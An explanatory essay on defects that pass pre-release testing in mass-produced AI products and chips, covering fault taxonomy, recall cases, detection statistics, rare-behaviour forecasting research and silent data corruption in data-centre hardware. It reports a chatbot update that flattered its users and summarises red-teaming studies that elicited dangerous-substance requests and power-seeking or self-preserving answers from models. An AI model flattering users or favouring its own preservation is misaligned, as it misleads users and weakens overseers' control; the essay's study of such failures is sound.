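# Defects in mass-produced AI that pass testing and appear in everyday use

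## What a defect is when the product is many copies of one AI

Companies release AI to the public in many copies. A chip maker ships a million copies of the same processor, a robotaxi company installs the same driving software in thousands of cars, and a chatbot company runs the same model on many servers. Before release, the maker tests a chip for a few minutes or a model for perhaps some weeks. People then use the product for far longer, in situations that nobody at the company tried. Some faults pass the tests and appear only during this use. Some processors occasionally miscalculate, a chatbot update flattered its users, and robotaxis pulled away past school buses whose stop arms were still out.

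### Units and fleets

A unit is one working copy of a product, and the fleet is all the units in use. The unit is easy to identify when the product is a chip or a vehicle, but harder when it is a talking toy. Many such toys contain little more than a microphone, a speaker and a wireless link, while a language model on a distant server composes the replies. The toy in the child's hands is the unit, but the part most likely to go wrong is the model, which also generates replies for thousands of other toys. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on defective products treat a connected voice-assistant service as a component of the product, so long as the product's manufacturer controls it.

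A served model runs on the company's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The unit is one running copy of the model, which usually spans more than one chip. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits each model across tens of chips or more, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

Every running copy loads the same weights, the numbers from training that determine how the model responds, so any defect in the weights is present in every copy. To run, the weights also need chips, a compiler that turns the model's calculations into instructions for those chips, code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and a system that routes each request to a server. All of these can differ between copies. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needed its own optimizations. The company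 held all three to what it called "strict equivalence standards". Engineers have to check for this equivalence because copying the weights doesn't guarantee it.

### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive stops being correct. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

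Suppose a chip has a flaw in one of its multiplying circuits. The flaw is the fault, and it stays dormant until a program uses the circuit in a way that triggers it. The circuit then stores a wrong bit, which is the error. The user may still see nothing, because the program may multiply the wrong number by zero or never use it, as *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the wrong number reaches the output, the service has failed, and if no warning accompanies it, the failure is a silent data corruption.

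The middle of this chain is hard to observe in a trained model. Nobody can pick out the wrong number among billions of weights, because each one is exactly what training produced. Engineers mostly have to work backwards from the failures.

A latent defect is a fault that is present but has not yet produced a visible failure. A test escape is a defect, or a defective unit, that gets through the test battery, the fixed set of checks a product must pass before release. The term "test escape" comes from chip making. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses it for chips whose manufacturing defects the factory's tests fail to detect. A defect that escaped testing is no longer latent once it causes a visible failure, but it is still a test escape.

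Mitra and colleagues separate defects that cause errors straight after manufacture from early-life failures, in which a chip degrades in service and starts making errors long before ordinary wear would explain them. They count an early-life failure as a test escape even if the chip computed everything correctly on the day of its test. That seems reasonable, since the weakness was already there, but it means that a test that only checks whether the chip's current answers are right cannot detect some escapes.

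A quirk is a small, stable, unintended habit that may or may not do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, used the word for the wordiness of its model Claude Opus 4.7. The extra text was a nuisance, but the wordiness also made the model better at hard problems.

### Shared and unit-specific defects

A shared defect is a fault in the design, model or software that every unit carries. A unit-specific defect affects only some units, though the maker meant them all to be identical. Chips can have both kinds. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, manufacturing flaws typically occur in different physical regions of each affected chip, while a design bug affects most or all of the chips in a batch. In vehicle software, a defect tends to affect every unit. When Waymo recalled its robotaxi software over the school-bus behaviour, it reported the defect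 in 100% of 3,067 systems (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In another recall in 2026, it again reported 100%, this time of 3,791 systems.

Testers can find a shared defect by testing one unit, but only in a situation that triggers it. Testing a thousand more units in other situations doesn't help. To find a unit-specific defect, they have to test the affected unit itself, because a clean result on another unit is little evidence that this one is sound. A new software version can fix a shared defect in every unit, but somebody has to remove a bad chip from its machine.

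A defect that affects only some copies of an AI does not have to be physical. If a company misconfigures one group of servers, the weights are fine everywhere, but users whose requests go to that group get bad answers.

American product liability law draws a similar line. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of that law by the American Law Institute, sets out categories of defect that courts have widely adopted. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints part of it. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate instructions or warnings are a third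 category.

The casebook's example is Ford v. Ledesma, a 2007 Texas case about a pickup truck whose rear axle assembly had come apart. A jury found a manufacturing defect, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that without that question, a jury might treat a design flaw as a manufacturing defect, and the driver would not have to prove that a safer design existed.

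So a unit-specific defect is roughly a manufacturing defect, and a shared defect is roughly a design defect. The match is inexact in two ways. Product liability law covers harm to people and property, so a model that becomes duller for everyone has a shared defect in the engineering sense but probably not in the legal one. "Intended design" is also hard to define for a trained model, because its makers choose the data and the rewards but do not write out the behaviour. A product liability litigator makes this point about home robots in a 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal news site. A failed sensor is an easy case, but if the robot's decision-making keeps changing after purchase, it is unclear which design a plaintiff would be challenging. Models whose weights stay fixed between releases are easier to handle, since engineers can at least compare any copy with the released file.

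### How makers check a model and a chip

After withdrawing a ChatGPT update in 2025, OpenAI described its checks in unusual detail in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A candidate model went through roughly these steps:

1. Offline evaluations. The company runs the model on stored sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, with no users involved, and treats the scores as a stand-in for usefulness.
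2. Expert spot checks. Staff who know the intended behaviour well spend time talking to the model and judge whether its answers feel right.
3. Safety evaluations. Some of these can block a launch, and in 2025 the blocking ones dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. The most advanced models get extra checks for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
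4. An A/B test. A small number of users receive the new model, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.
5. Release, with monitoring. The update in question reached all users over two days, and staff then watched early usage and feedback.

Many companies release a new version in stages, giving it to a small share of users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, starts with small "canary" groups. The ordinary software around a model is also checked as other software is. Anthropic said a bug in its coding agent, Claude Code, got through code review by people and machines, tests of single functions and of the whole program, automated verification, and everyday use by its own staff. The company has since promised more gradual rollouts and "soak periods", meaning time under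 observation before a wider release, for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

Chip factories use scan tests, in which equipment loads a pattern of ones and zeros directly into the storage cells inside the chip, lets the circuits act on it, and compares the result with the expected one. Software generates these patterns from simplified models of how circuits break. Factories also use system-level tests, in which the chip runs actual workloads. They run both kinds of test at chosen voltages, frequencies and temperatures because a marginal chip can fail at one setting and work at the next. They also use burn-in, which stresses chips with voltage and heat so that weak ones fail before they reach customers. Mitra and colleagues report that the industry often regards more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical, which rules out workload tests that run for hours.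 Large buyers such as Google therefore test chips again once they are in assembled machines, and keep testing while the machines are in service.

A factory tests every unit briefly, mainly to find defects specific to that unit, and relies on the design being right. A model company instead tests one version at length and then copies it. This testing is mainly meant to find defects that all the copies would share, and it relies on the copying being faithful. Neither assumption is safe. For example, Avižienis and colleagues noted in 2004 that makers typically keep finding design faults throughout a processor's life and publish them in periodic lists of errata.

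### Three hard cases

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten long delays, and in April it restored the old setting after users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Although nothing had malfunctioned, the decision fits a category that Avižienis and colleagues call deliberate, non-malicious faults. These often result from trade-offs, and developers may recognize them as faults only after the outcome proves unacceptable. On that view the lowered default was a shared defect. It was hardly a test escape, because Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and the company had accepted the loss, misjudging how much users would mind.

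The second case is a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors, which some people found delightful and others annoying. A single mention is harmless, so this is a quirk, and whether it is also a defect depends on how often it recurs and who is reading. It matters for the study of testing even though it is harmless, because an unintended habit passed the same kind of checks that are supposed to stop harmful ones.

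A product can also follow its maker's specification and break the law. From October 2020, some Tesla cars could roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the driver had enabled the feature and the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby. This is illegal in most places, as The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Models Over 'Rolling Stops'* (2022) noted. After two meetings with the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) put the proportion with the defect at 100%, though the company knew of no crashes. Although the feature worked as designed, Tesla had to tell owners in its *Important Safety Recall* letter that a safety defect existed. Comparing the cars with their specification could not have revealed the defect, because the specification itself was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues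 would call this a specification fault.

### Whose standard counts

The most useful rule is probably to call a fault a defect if it breaches the maker's, the users' or the regulator's standard, and to say whose standard it breaches.

The maker's standard is useful because it gives testers something definite to test against. OpenAI's published standard, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. But a written standard doesn't help catch defects until somebody builds a test for it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked flattery. A deeper problem, as the rolling stops show, is that a maker cannot find its own bad decisions by checking that the product obeys them.

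American courts have long argued over the users' standard. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The rival risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the alternatives. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectations test in favour of risk-utility. Critics find the consumer-expectations test vague and easy for juries to misuse, while many supporters think it best serves the plaintiff-friendly aims of product liability law. AI products add another difficulty because users may like a fault at first, as the people who tried the flattering update in the A/B test seemed to. Users also want different things. Anthropic lowered the reasoning default partly because some users had complained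 about delays.

Regulators can force a company to fix a defect, but their authority is narrow and they can be slow. Vehicle-safety law does not cover goblins or a duller coding assistant, and the rolling-stop feature was on the road for 15 months before the recall.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines two of these standards. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, including software. A better version does not by itself make the old one defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was a software update under its control. It can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone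 to discover the defect. If a manufacturer used this defence for a fault that passed every test, a court would have to decide whether better testing could have found it at the time.

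## Why short tests miss rare and diluted faults

Whether better testing could have found a fault depends mostly on how often the fault appears and how many chances testers gave it to appear. A fairly common fault can also get through if it makes answers only slightly worse on average and ordinary variation hides the drop. In both cases, simple arithmetic gives hard limits on what a few days of testing can show.

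### Rare faults

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of messages, and testers send n unrelated messages. Each message has a 1 − p chance of not triggering the fault, so the chance that none of them triggers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli derived the same expression at NASA for software that controls things like aircraft and nuclear reactors (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993).

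A fault that appears in 1 of 200,000 messages has about a 5% chance of showing up in a test of 10,000 prompts. Testers need about 600,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the product then handles 10 million messages a day, the fault appears about 50 times on the first day.

| Fault appears in | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance | Appearances a day at 10 million messages |
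|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5% | 600,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million | 1 |

By the same formula, if n trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 10,000 clean prompts are compatible with a fault in 1 of every 3,300 messages, or about 3,000 failures a day at 10 million messages a day.

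Even this assumes that the trials are independent and that someone recognises the failure when it happens. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question are not 10,000 independent trials. For a defect that affects only some units, 10,000 prompts sent to a single machine count as one trial. A plausible wrong answer is also harder to recognise than a crash.

### Diluted faults

Many faults cause no obvious failure but lower the share of tasks that a model completes, so testers must distinguish the drop from random variation. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a model that passes 70% in the long run will typically score about 1.4 percentage points above or below that by chance.

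Testers commonly plan a comparison so that it raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when two versions are equally good (5% significance) and catches a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). If the versions pass fractions a and b of their tasks, each version needs roughly this many:

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 7.85 follows from the two targets. Telling 70% from 67% takes about 3,800 tasks per version.

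Because the difference in pass rates is squared in the denominator, diluting a fault sharply raises the number of tasks needed to detect it. Suppose a fault affects 1 request in 100 and cuts success on those requests from 70% to 50%. Users who run into it get a much worse product, but the overall pass rate falls by only 0.2 points, to 69.8%. Detecting that drop takes about 825,000 tasks per version. If the testers knew which requests the fault affected and tested only those, they would need about 90 per version.

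Paired comparisons reduce these numbers, often by a lot. The testers give both versions the same tasks and look only at the tasks where the results differ. Both versions pass the easy tasks and fail the impossible ones, so differences in difficulty cancel out. How much this saves depends on how often the versions disagree:

| Comparison | Tasks to detect 70% v. 67% | Tasks to detect 70% v. 69.8% |
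|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 3,800 | 825,000 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 10% of them | 870 | 196,000 |
| Same tasks, results differ only because of the fault | 260 | 3,900 |

Most language models cannot achieve the bottom row because they choose their words partly at random, so the same version will pass some tasks on one run and fail them on another. At the other extreme, if every task had an independent 70% chance of success on each run, two runs would disagree on 42% of tasks and pairing would give no advantage. Real test sets fall somewhere in between. Testers can reduce some of the randomness by running each task several times and averaging the results, but this requires more runs. Even in the best case, only about eight of 3,900 tasks would have a changed result, and the decision to hold back a release would depend on those eight.

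### The mix of situations

All these figures assume that the test messages resemble the real ones. Engineers call the real mix the operational profile, which Musa (1999) defined as the complete set of a product's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In Musa's example of a telephone product, 18% of operations are answered voice calls to people without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones, and 15% are faxes. Testers who draw their cases in these proportions can use the failure rate in the test to forecast the failure rate in use.

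An input that makes ordinary software fail will do so every time the software is in the same state. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) argued that the randomness in failures comes from the users. Their development process at IBM therefore required a specification of how people would use the program as well as what it should do. A language model adds a second source of chance, since the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

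A profile describes one group of users at one time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert test results from one environment to another. Usage also shifts after release. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed the faults in a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the kinds of event that triggered them changed. If the test battery doesn't include the situation that triggers a fault, p is zero during the test and no value of n will reveal it.

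### What the classical studies found

Some of the best evidence that very rare faults exist comes from E. N. Adams, who collected data on failures in IBM's software for years and published the results in 1984. Mills and colleagues report that, in Adams's data, individual faults in stable released products caused failures at intervals ranging from 18 months to more than 5,000 years of running time. More than half the faults had intervals above 1,500 years. Customers could encounter such faults only because so many of them ran the software. If 5,000 machines run a program, a fault with a 5,000-year interval causes a failure on one of them about once a year.

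In the same data, removing over 60% of the faults would have cut the failure rate by less than 3%, because a few frequent faults caused nearly all the failures. Tests find these frequent faults, so the very rare ones matter mainly when a single failure is serious or when the fleet is so big that even a small share of failures affects many people.

It is unclear how far the IBM proportions apply to AI. In the mailing-list post *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) describes Adams's data set as tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine usage.

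Littlewood and Strigini show that this spread of rates makes debugging less effective over time. In one command and control system, testers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The testers had removed the frequent faults early, so later faults took longer to find and fixing them improved the program less.

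Both 1993 papers also cover how much testing it would take to establish the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli started from a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years. They also projected reliability from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 for the first bug to 0.0008 for the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing.

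Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, someone who has watched a system run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will fail within the next t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore supports only even odds of surviving the next thousand, which a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis drives in 20 minutes. Anyone who claims after a thousand hours of testing that a system typically runs for a million hours before failing must essentially have believed it before the test began.

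Chatbots don't have to meet a target of one failure in a billion flights, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testing could support more modest targets. But the results still apply in one respect, because whether users encounter a fault before testers do depends on the ratio of use to testing. For a popular AI product, this ratio is enormous even when the reliability target is ordinary.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

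A test that finds several kinds of failure also provides some information about the kinds it missed. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is an estimate of the chance that the next trial will show a kind of failure not seen before. It is calculated by dividing the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once by the number of trials.

It works because a kind of failure with rate p has probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in n trials, and probability p(1 − p)ⁿ of not appearing in n trials and then appearing in the next. For rare kinds, the first probability divided by n nearly equals the second, and this remains true when the probabilities are summed over all kinds.

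If 10,000 test conversations reveal twelve kinds of failure, and four of those kinds appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 4 in 10,000 future conversations will fail in ways the testers haven't seen. At 10 million conversations a day, that is about 4,000 a day. The testers would not know what these failures were, how serious they were, or whether they came from one unknown fault or a thousand. They would also need a sensible way to decide when two failures are of the same kind, which is hard when the failure is bad prose. If the test shows no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the rule of three gives a more realistic figure.

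### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at large scale from a small test in which none had occurred. A single answer carries little information because it is either harmful or harmless. If testers put the same question to the model many times, or calculate the probability that it gives a particular harmful answer, they get a number between 0 and 1, called the question's elicitation probability. Two questions that have never drawn a harmful answer may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

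The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred questions from the same source as the questions in real use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. With 1,000 questions, the top score has a rarity of 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the rarity that matters, such as 1 in 100,000 for a product that will receive 100,000 questions.

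The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In many kinds of data, the distribution of the highest values approaches one of three standard forms. For one of these, the Gumbel, the plot is straight at high enough values.

The researchers tested this on Claude models with computer-written questions designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average miss was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by about 250-fold on average. It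 also made the more dangerous error, forecasting too low, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

The forecasts were also good on a second problem, predicting whether any of many system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) would make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on the probability scale.

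A rough forecast is much more useful to a company about to release a model than a row of zeros. But the deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of questions and real traffic at billions a day. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. For mass-produced products, the most important limit is probably that someone has to name the behaviour in advance. Nobody would have thought to forecast how often a model would mention goblins, as one can for instructions on making chlorine gas.

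Later work has mainly reduced the computation these measurements need. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing how misleading single answers can be. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Judged only on their most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random answers per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

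Taking 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the altered model produces a hundred times too often therefore counts as a hundredth of an answer. This gave about the same estimates as sampling the real model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. An innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the request differently.

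In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior without access to the model's internals. They work in stages, for example looking first for fairly long answers, then for longer ones among prompts similar to those that worked, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Three stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long answers. However, the prompts were constructed mathematically rather than taken from users, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026) instead presents a method for training the model so that its worst failures can be forecast more accurately.

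### Must some faults appear first in use?

Put together, these results support an argument that testing before release cannot be enough for a product with a large fleet. It has five premises:

1. Makers stop testing after some finite number of trials.
2. A fault that appears much less than once in that many trials will probably not appear in the test.
3. The fleet soon goes through far more trials than the testers did.
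4. Products contain faults that are too rare for the test but common enough for the fleet.
5. No other evidence available before release rules these faults out.

If all five hold, users will be the first to meet some faults.

Testing clearly stops at some point, and the claim about missed faults follows directly from the detection formula. The gap between the amount of testing and the amount of use is well documented for popular chatbots, though it may not exist for a robot that sells forty copies. Whether there are faults that testing misses but everyday use reveals is an empirical question. Adams's data support their existence in conventional software, and the jump from 1.6% to 74% supports it for at least one kind of language-model failure.

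Engineers don't rely on testing alone, and they might also point to the maker's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases in a row, that probability is 11/12, which is far too low to exclude a rare fault, and the calculation assumes that the next release resembles the last ten. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the proof covers only what the specification describes, and nobody has a formal specification of a good conversation.

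A better objection is that testers can use stress to make a fault appear more often than it naturally would. If some form of stress makes the 1-in-200,000 fault a hundred times more frequent, 10,000 prompts have a more than 99% chance of triggering it at least once. Chip makers do this with heat and voltage, and red-teamers apply similar pressure to a model. This is clearly worth doing as a way of finding faults.

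Stress testing has two weaknesses. First, it reveals only the faults that respond to stress, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that software usually fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable strain. Second, it distorts the failure rate. An attack may uncover a failure that ordinary users would almost never trigger, and Eshra and colleagues note that automated red-teaming shows how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Importance sampling corrects this for a model's answers, because testers can calculate how much they have inflated each answer's probability, but for most other kinds of stress nobody knows the size of the distortion.

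Testers can also target their items instead of choosing them at random. For the diluted fault above, testers who know where to look need 90 tasks instead of 825,000. Concentrating on dangerous situations, recent changes and past trouble spots makes sense for the same reason. But the gain comes entirely from knowing where the fault is likely to be. Every test moved to a suspected area leaves fewer for the areas nobody suspects, so a fault there is less likely to turn up than under random sampling. A sensible battery probably combines targeted items for known dangers with a random sample of realistic use for the rest.

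A large AI company can afford to run the 600,000 prompts, and the cost falls every year as models get cheaper. The difficulty is in judging the answers. The run would contain about three examples of the 1-in-200,000 fault. Even if an automatic judge recognised the fault, it would hide those three among about 600 false alarms if it wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 1,000. Butler and Finelli already noted that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

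The argument survives these objections, but in a weaker form than its conclusion might suggest. Better tests catch more faults, and how many more depends on how much the testers know about what could go wrong. Some faults will still be left for users to find, as long as the fleet is large and the product complicated. But this doesn't excuse the failure to catch any particular fault. Even a small evaluation of flattery might well have caught the problem with the flattering ChatGPT update, so its release was hardly a case of bad luck with a rare fault.

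The same arithmetic can be used to plan a staged release. If a company receives 10 million messages a day and gives a new version to 1% of users, that version handles 600,000 messages in six days. The 1-in-200,000 fault then has a 95% chance of occurring at least once while 99% of users still have the old version. The company would still have to notice the fault, which would occur about three times in those 600,000 messages.

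## Faulty chips that pass factory tests

A staged release does little to reveal defects that affect only some units, since the first users may have units without the defect. The best-documented cases come from data centres. Google, Meta and ByteDance (the Chinese company that created TikTok) own huge numbers of chips, can keep testing them for years, and have published some of what they found.

### How many chips get through

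Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres eventually prove to be faulty despite passing factory tests. The industry expects no more than 100 to 500 per million for ordinary computing chips. The estimate is based on the number of chips that vendors replaced, excluding those replaced for other reasons, such as design bugs. Google does not fully diagnose most replaced chips, because that would cost more than it is worth, so the figure is less certain than a count of confirmed defects.

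Many faulty chips that pass factory tests cause crashes or trigger hardware error checks, which alerts engineers to the problem. About 1,000 per million chips can cause silent data corruption, which gives no such warning. Across 11 of Google's computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. Factories tested the newer generations more thoroughly, but the rate did not clearly improve. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) also reports a rate of about one chip in a thousand at Meta.

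The number of bad chips does not measure how often programs go wrong. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) noted that no public data existed on how often programs in large fleets produce corrupted results. Mitra and colleagues provide part of the answer by measuring how often known bad chips produce errors.

### What a factory test can catch

Google ran many test programs on processors it knew could corrupt data. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or about one error every 1,220 hours. If errors came at a constant rate, a ten-minute test would catch about 1 in 7,300 such chips, and a test would have to run for about five months to have a 95% chance of catching a given chip.

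Chips can be tested for more than ten minutes. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering gives 40 to 60 minutes as typical for the system-level test of a server processor, although Mitra and colleagues put the practical limit at several minutes. On the same assumptions, an hour of testing would still catch only 1 in 1,220 faulty chips. A fleet of a million chips would contain about 1,000 that can corrupt data, and if each made errors at the median rate, together they would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day.

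This calculation leaves out several factors. Some chips make errors far more often than the median chip, and others far less often. The rate also depends on what the chip is doing. A test that uses the weak circuit at a voltage where it fails may reveal the fault in seconds, while another test could run for years without triggering it. Google measured the rate with its own programs, not with a factory's tests. A chip that deteriorates after delivery may make no errors on the day of the test. These omissions push the answer in different directions, so 1 in 7,300 is best taken as an illustration of the difficulty, not as any factory's actual success rate.

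Testing every possible calculation would take too long. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers. There are 2³² possible pairs, which take about four seconds to test at a billion additions a second, already a long time for one function of one small circuit. For two 64-bit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing them at the same rate would take about 10²² years.

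Factories therefore rely on the simplified fault models behind scan tests. One classic model assumes a wire is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Many real defects are subtler. For instance, a contact with slightly too much resistance may delay a signal just enough to matter when the chip is hot or the voltage dips. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for defects that do not depend on timing, over 90% of detections cannot be explained by the models, so the test patterns catch most of those chips by luck.

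### The same instruction with different results

Even testing a chip on every input would not be enough to rule out a fault, because a faulty chip can get the same calculation right at one moment and wrong at the next. Vavelidou and colleagues show how this can happen even when the fault never changes.

In one simulation, a simple processor had a signal permanently stuck on. The signal normally indicates that a number an instruction needs has arrived. A short program loaded a number from memory, then ran the same multiplication on it twice. The first multiplication started too early and used zero in place of the missing number. The number had arrived by the second multiplication, so that answer was correct. The instruction and its inputs were the same both times, but the execution context was different. The execution context is everything else about the state of the chip, including which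 instructions ran just before, what its caches hold, and its voltage and temperature.

Their tool, ITHICA, uses this inconsistency to find bad chips. It adds a second copy of an instruction to a program and compares the two results. Testers don't need to know the right answer, so they can turn almost any program into a test. The method cannot detect a fault that gives the same wrong answer every time, but the researchers argue that factories are more likely to catch those faults because a test can trigger them in any context.

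The team ran ITHICA on more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service as suspect or confirmed faulty. It found faults in 100 of them. Modified versions of Google's own test programs caught 89, which was 39% more than the programs' built-in checks caught. The other 11 failed only on programs that imitate everyday work in Google's data centres and have no built-in checks. The remaining servers may be sound, or they may have faults that none of these programs triggered.

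The researchers also set aside 20 confirmed-faulty servers and tested each for more than 2,000 hours. Six never produced an error, although each had failed at least one earlier test. On the other 14, the team ran the instructions that had gone wrong alone in a loop for 100 hours, including with the inputs on which they had failed. Only one server failed these tests. Another failed on short sequences of instructions, and the rest failed only on longer sequences or whole programs.

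Running a suspect instruction more often did not reliably help either. Of the 22 servers that only one program had detected, the researchers found 13 where another program used the failing instruction more heavily without producing an error. This is fairly strong evidence for testing with long and varied programs, at least on processors like Google's. It also explains why a chip can pass a short factory test that uses its faulty part thousands of times.

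### Faulty chips in AI training

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in training language models, and their faults can be just as hard to reproduce. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same saved point. In six runs the loss, a measure of the model's error, jumped, each time at a different step. The cause turned out to be a defective GPU, whereas a software bug would normally make the loss jump at the same step in each run.

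The researchers studied 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When three of them multiplied matrices, the error rate depended on the number format and the size of the numbers. One GPU made errors only for certain ranges of values, and those errors were typically smaller than 0.001. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal. Attaching detailed monitoring made two of the GPUs fail less often, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

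Standard microbenchmarks, which are small synthetic stress tests, missed over 60% of the defective GPUs. ByteDance had more success by rerunning the exact training workload that had gone wrong:

1. Engineers make training repeatable by fixing the random choices and the order of additions. The order matters because computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum.
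2. They divide the cluster into two halves, give both the same data, and compare compact fingerprints of the results passed between stages of the model. Sound chips should agree to the last bit. If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is wrong, a third group of machines settles it.
3. They remove the suspect group so that training can resume, usually within an hour.
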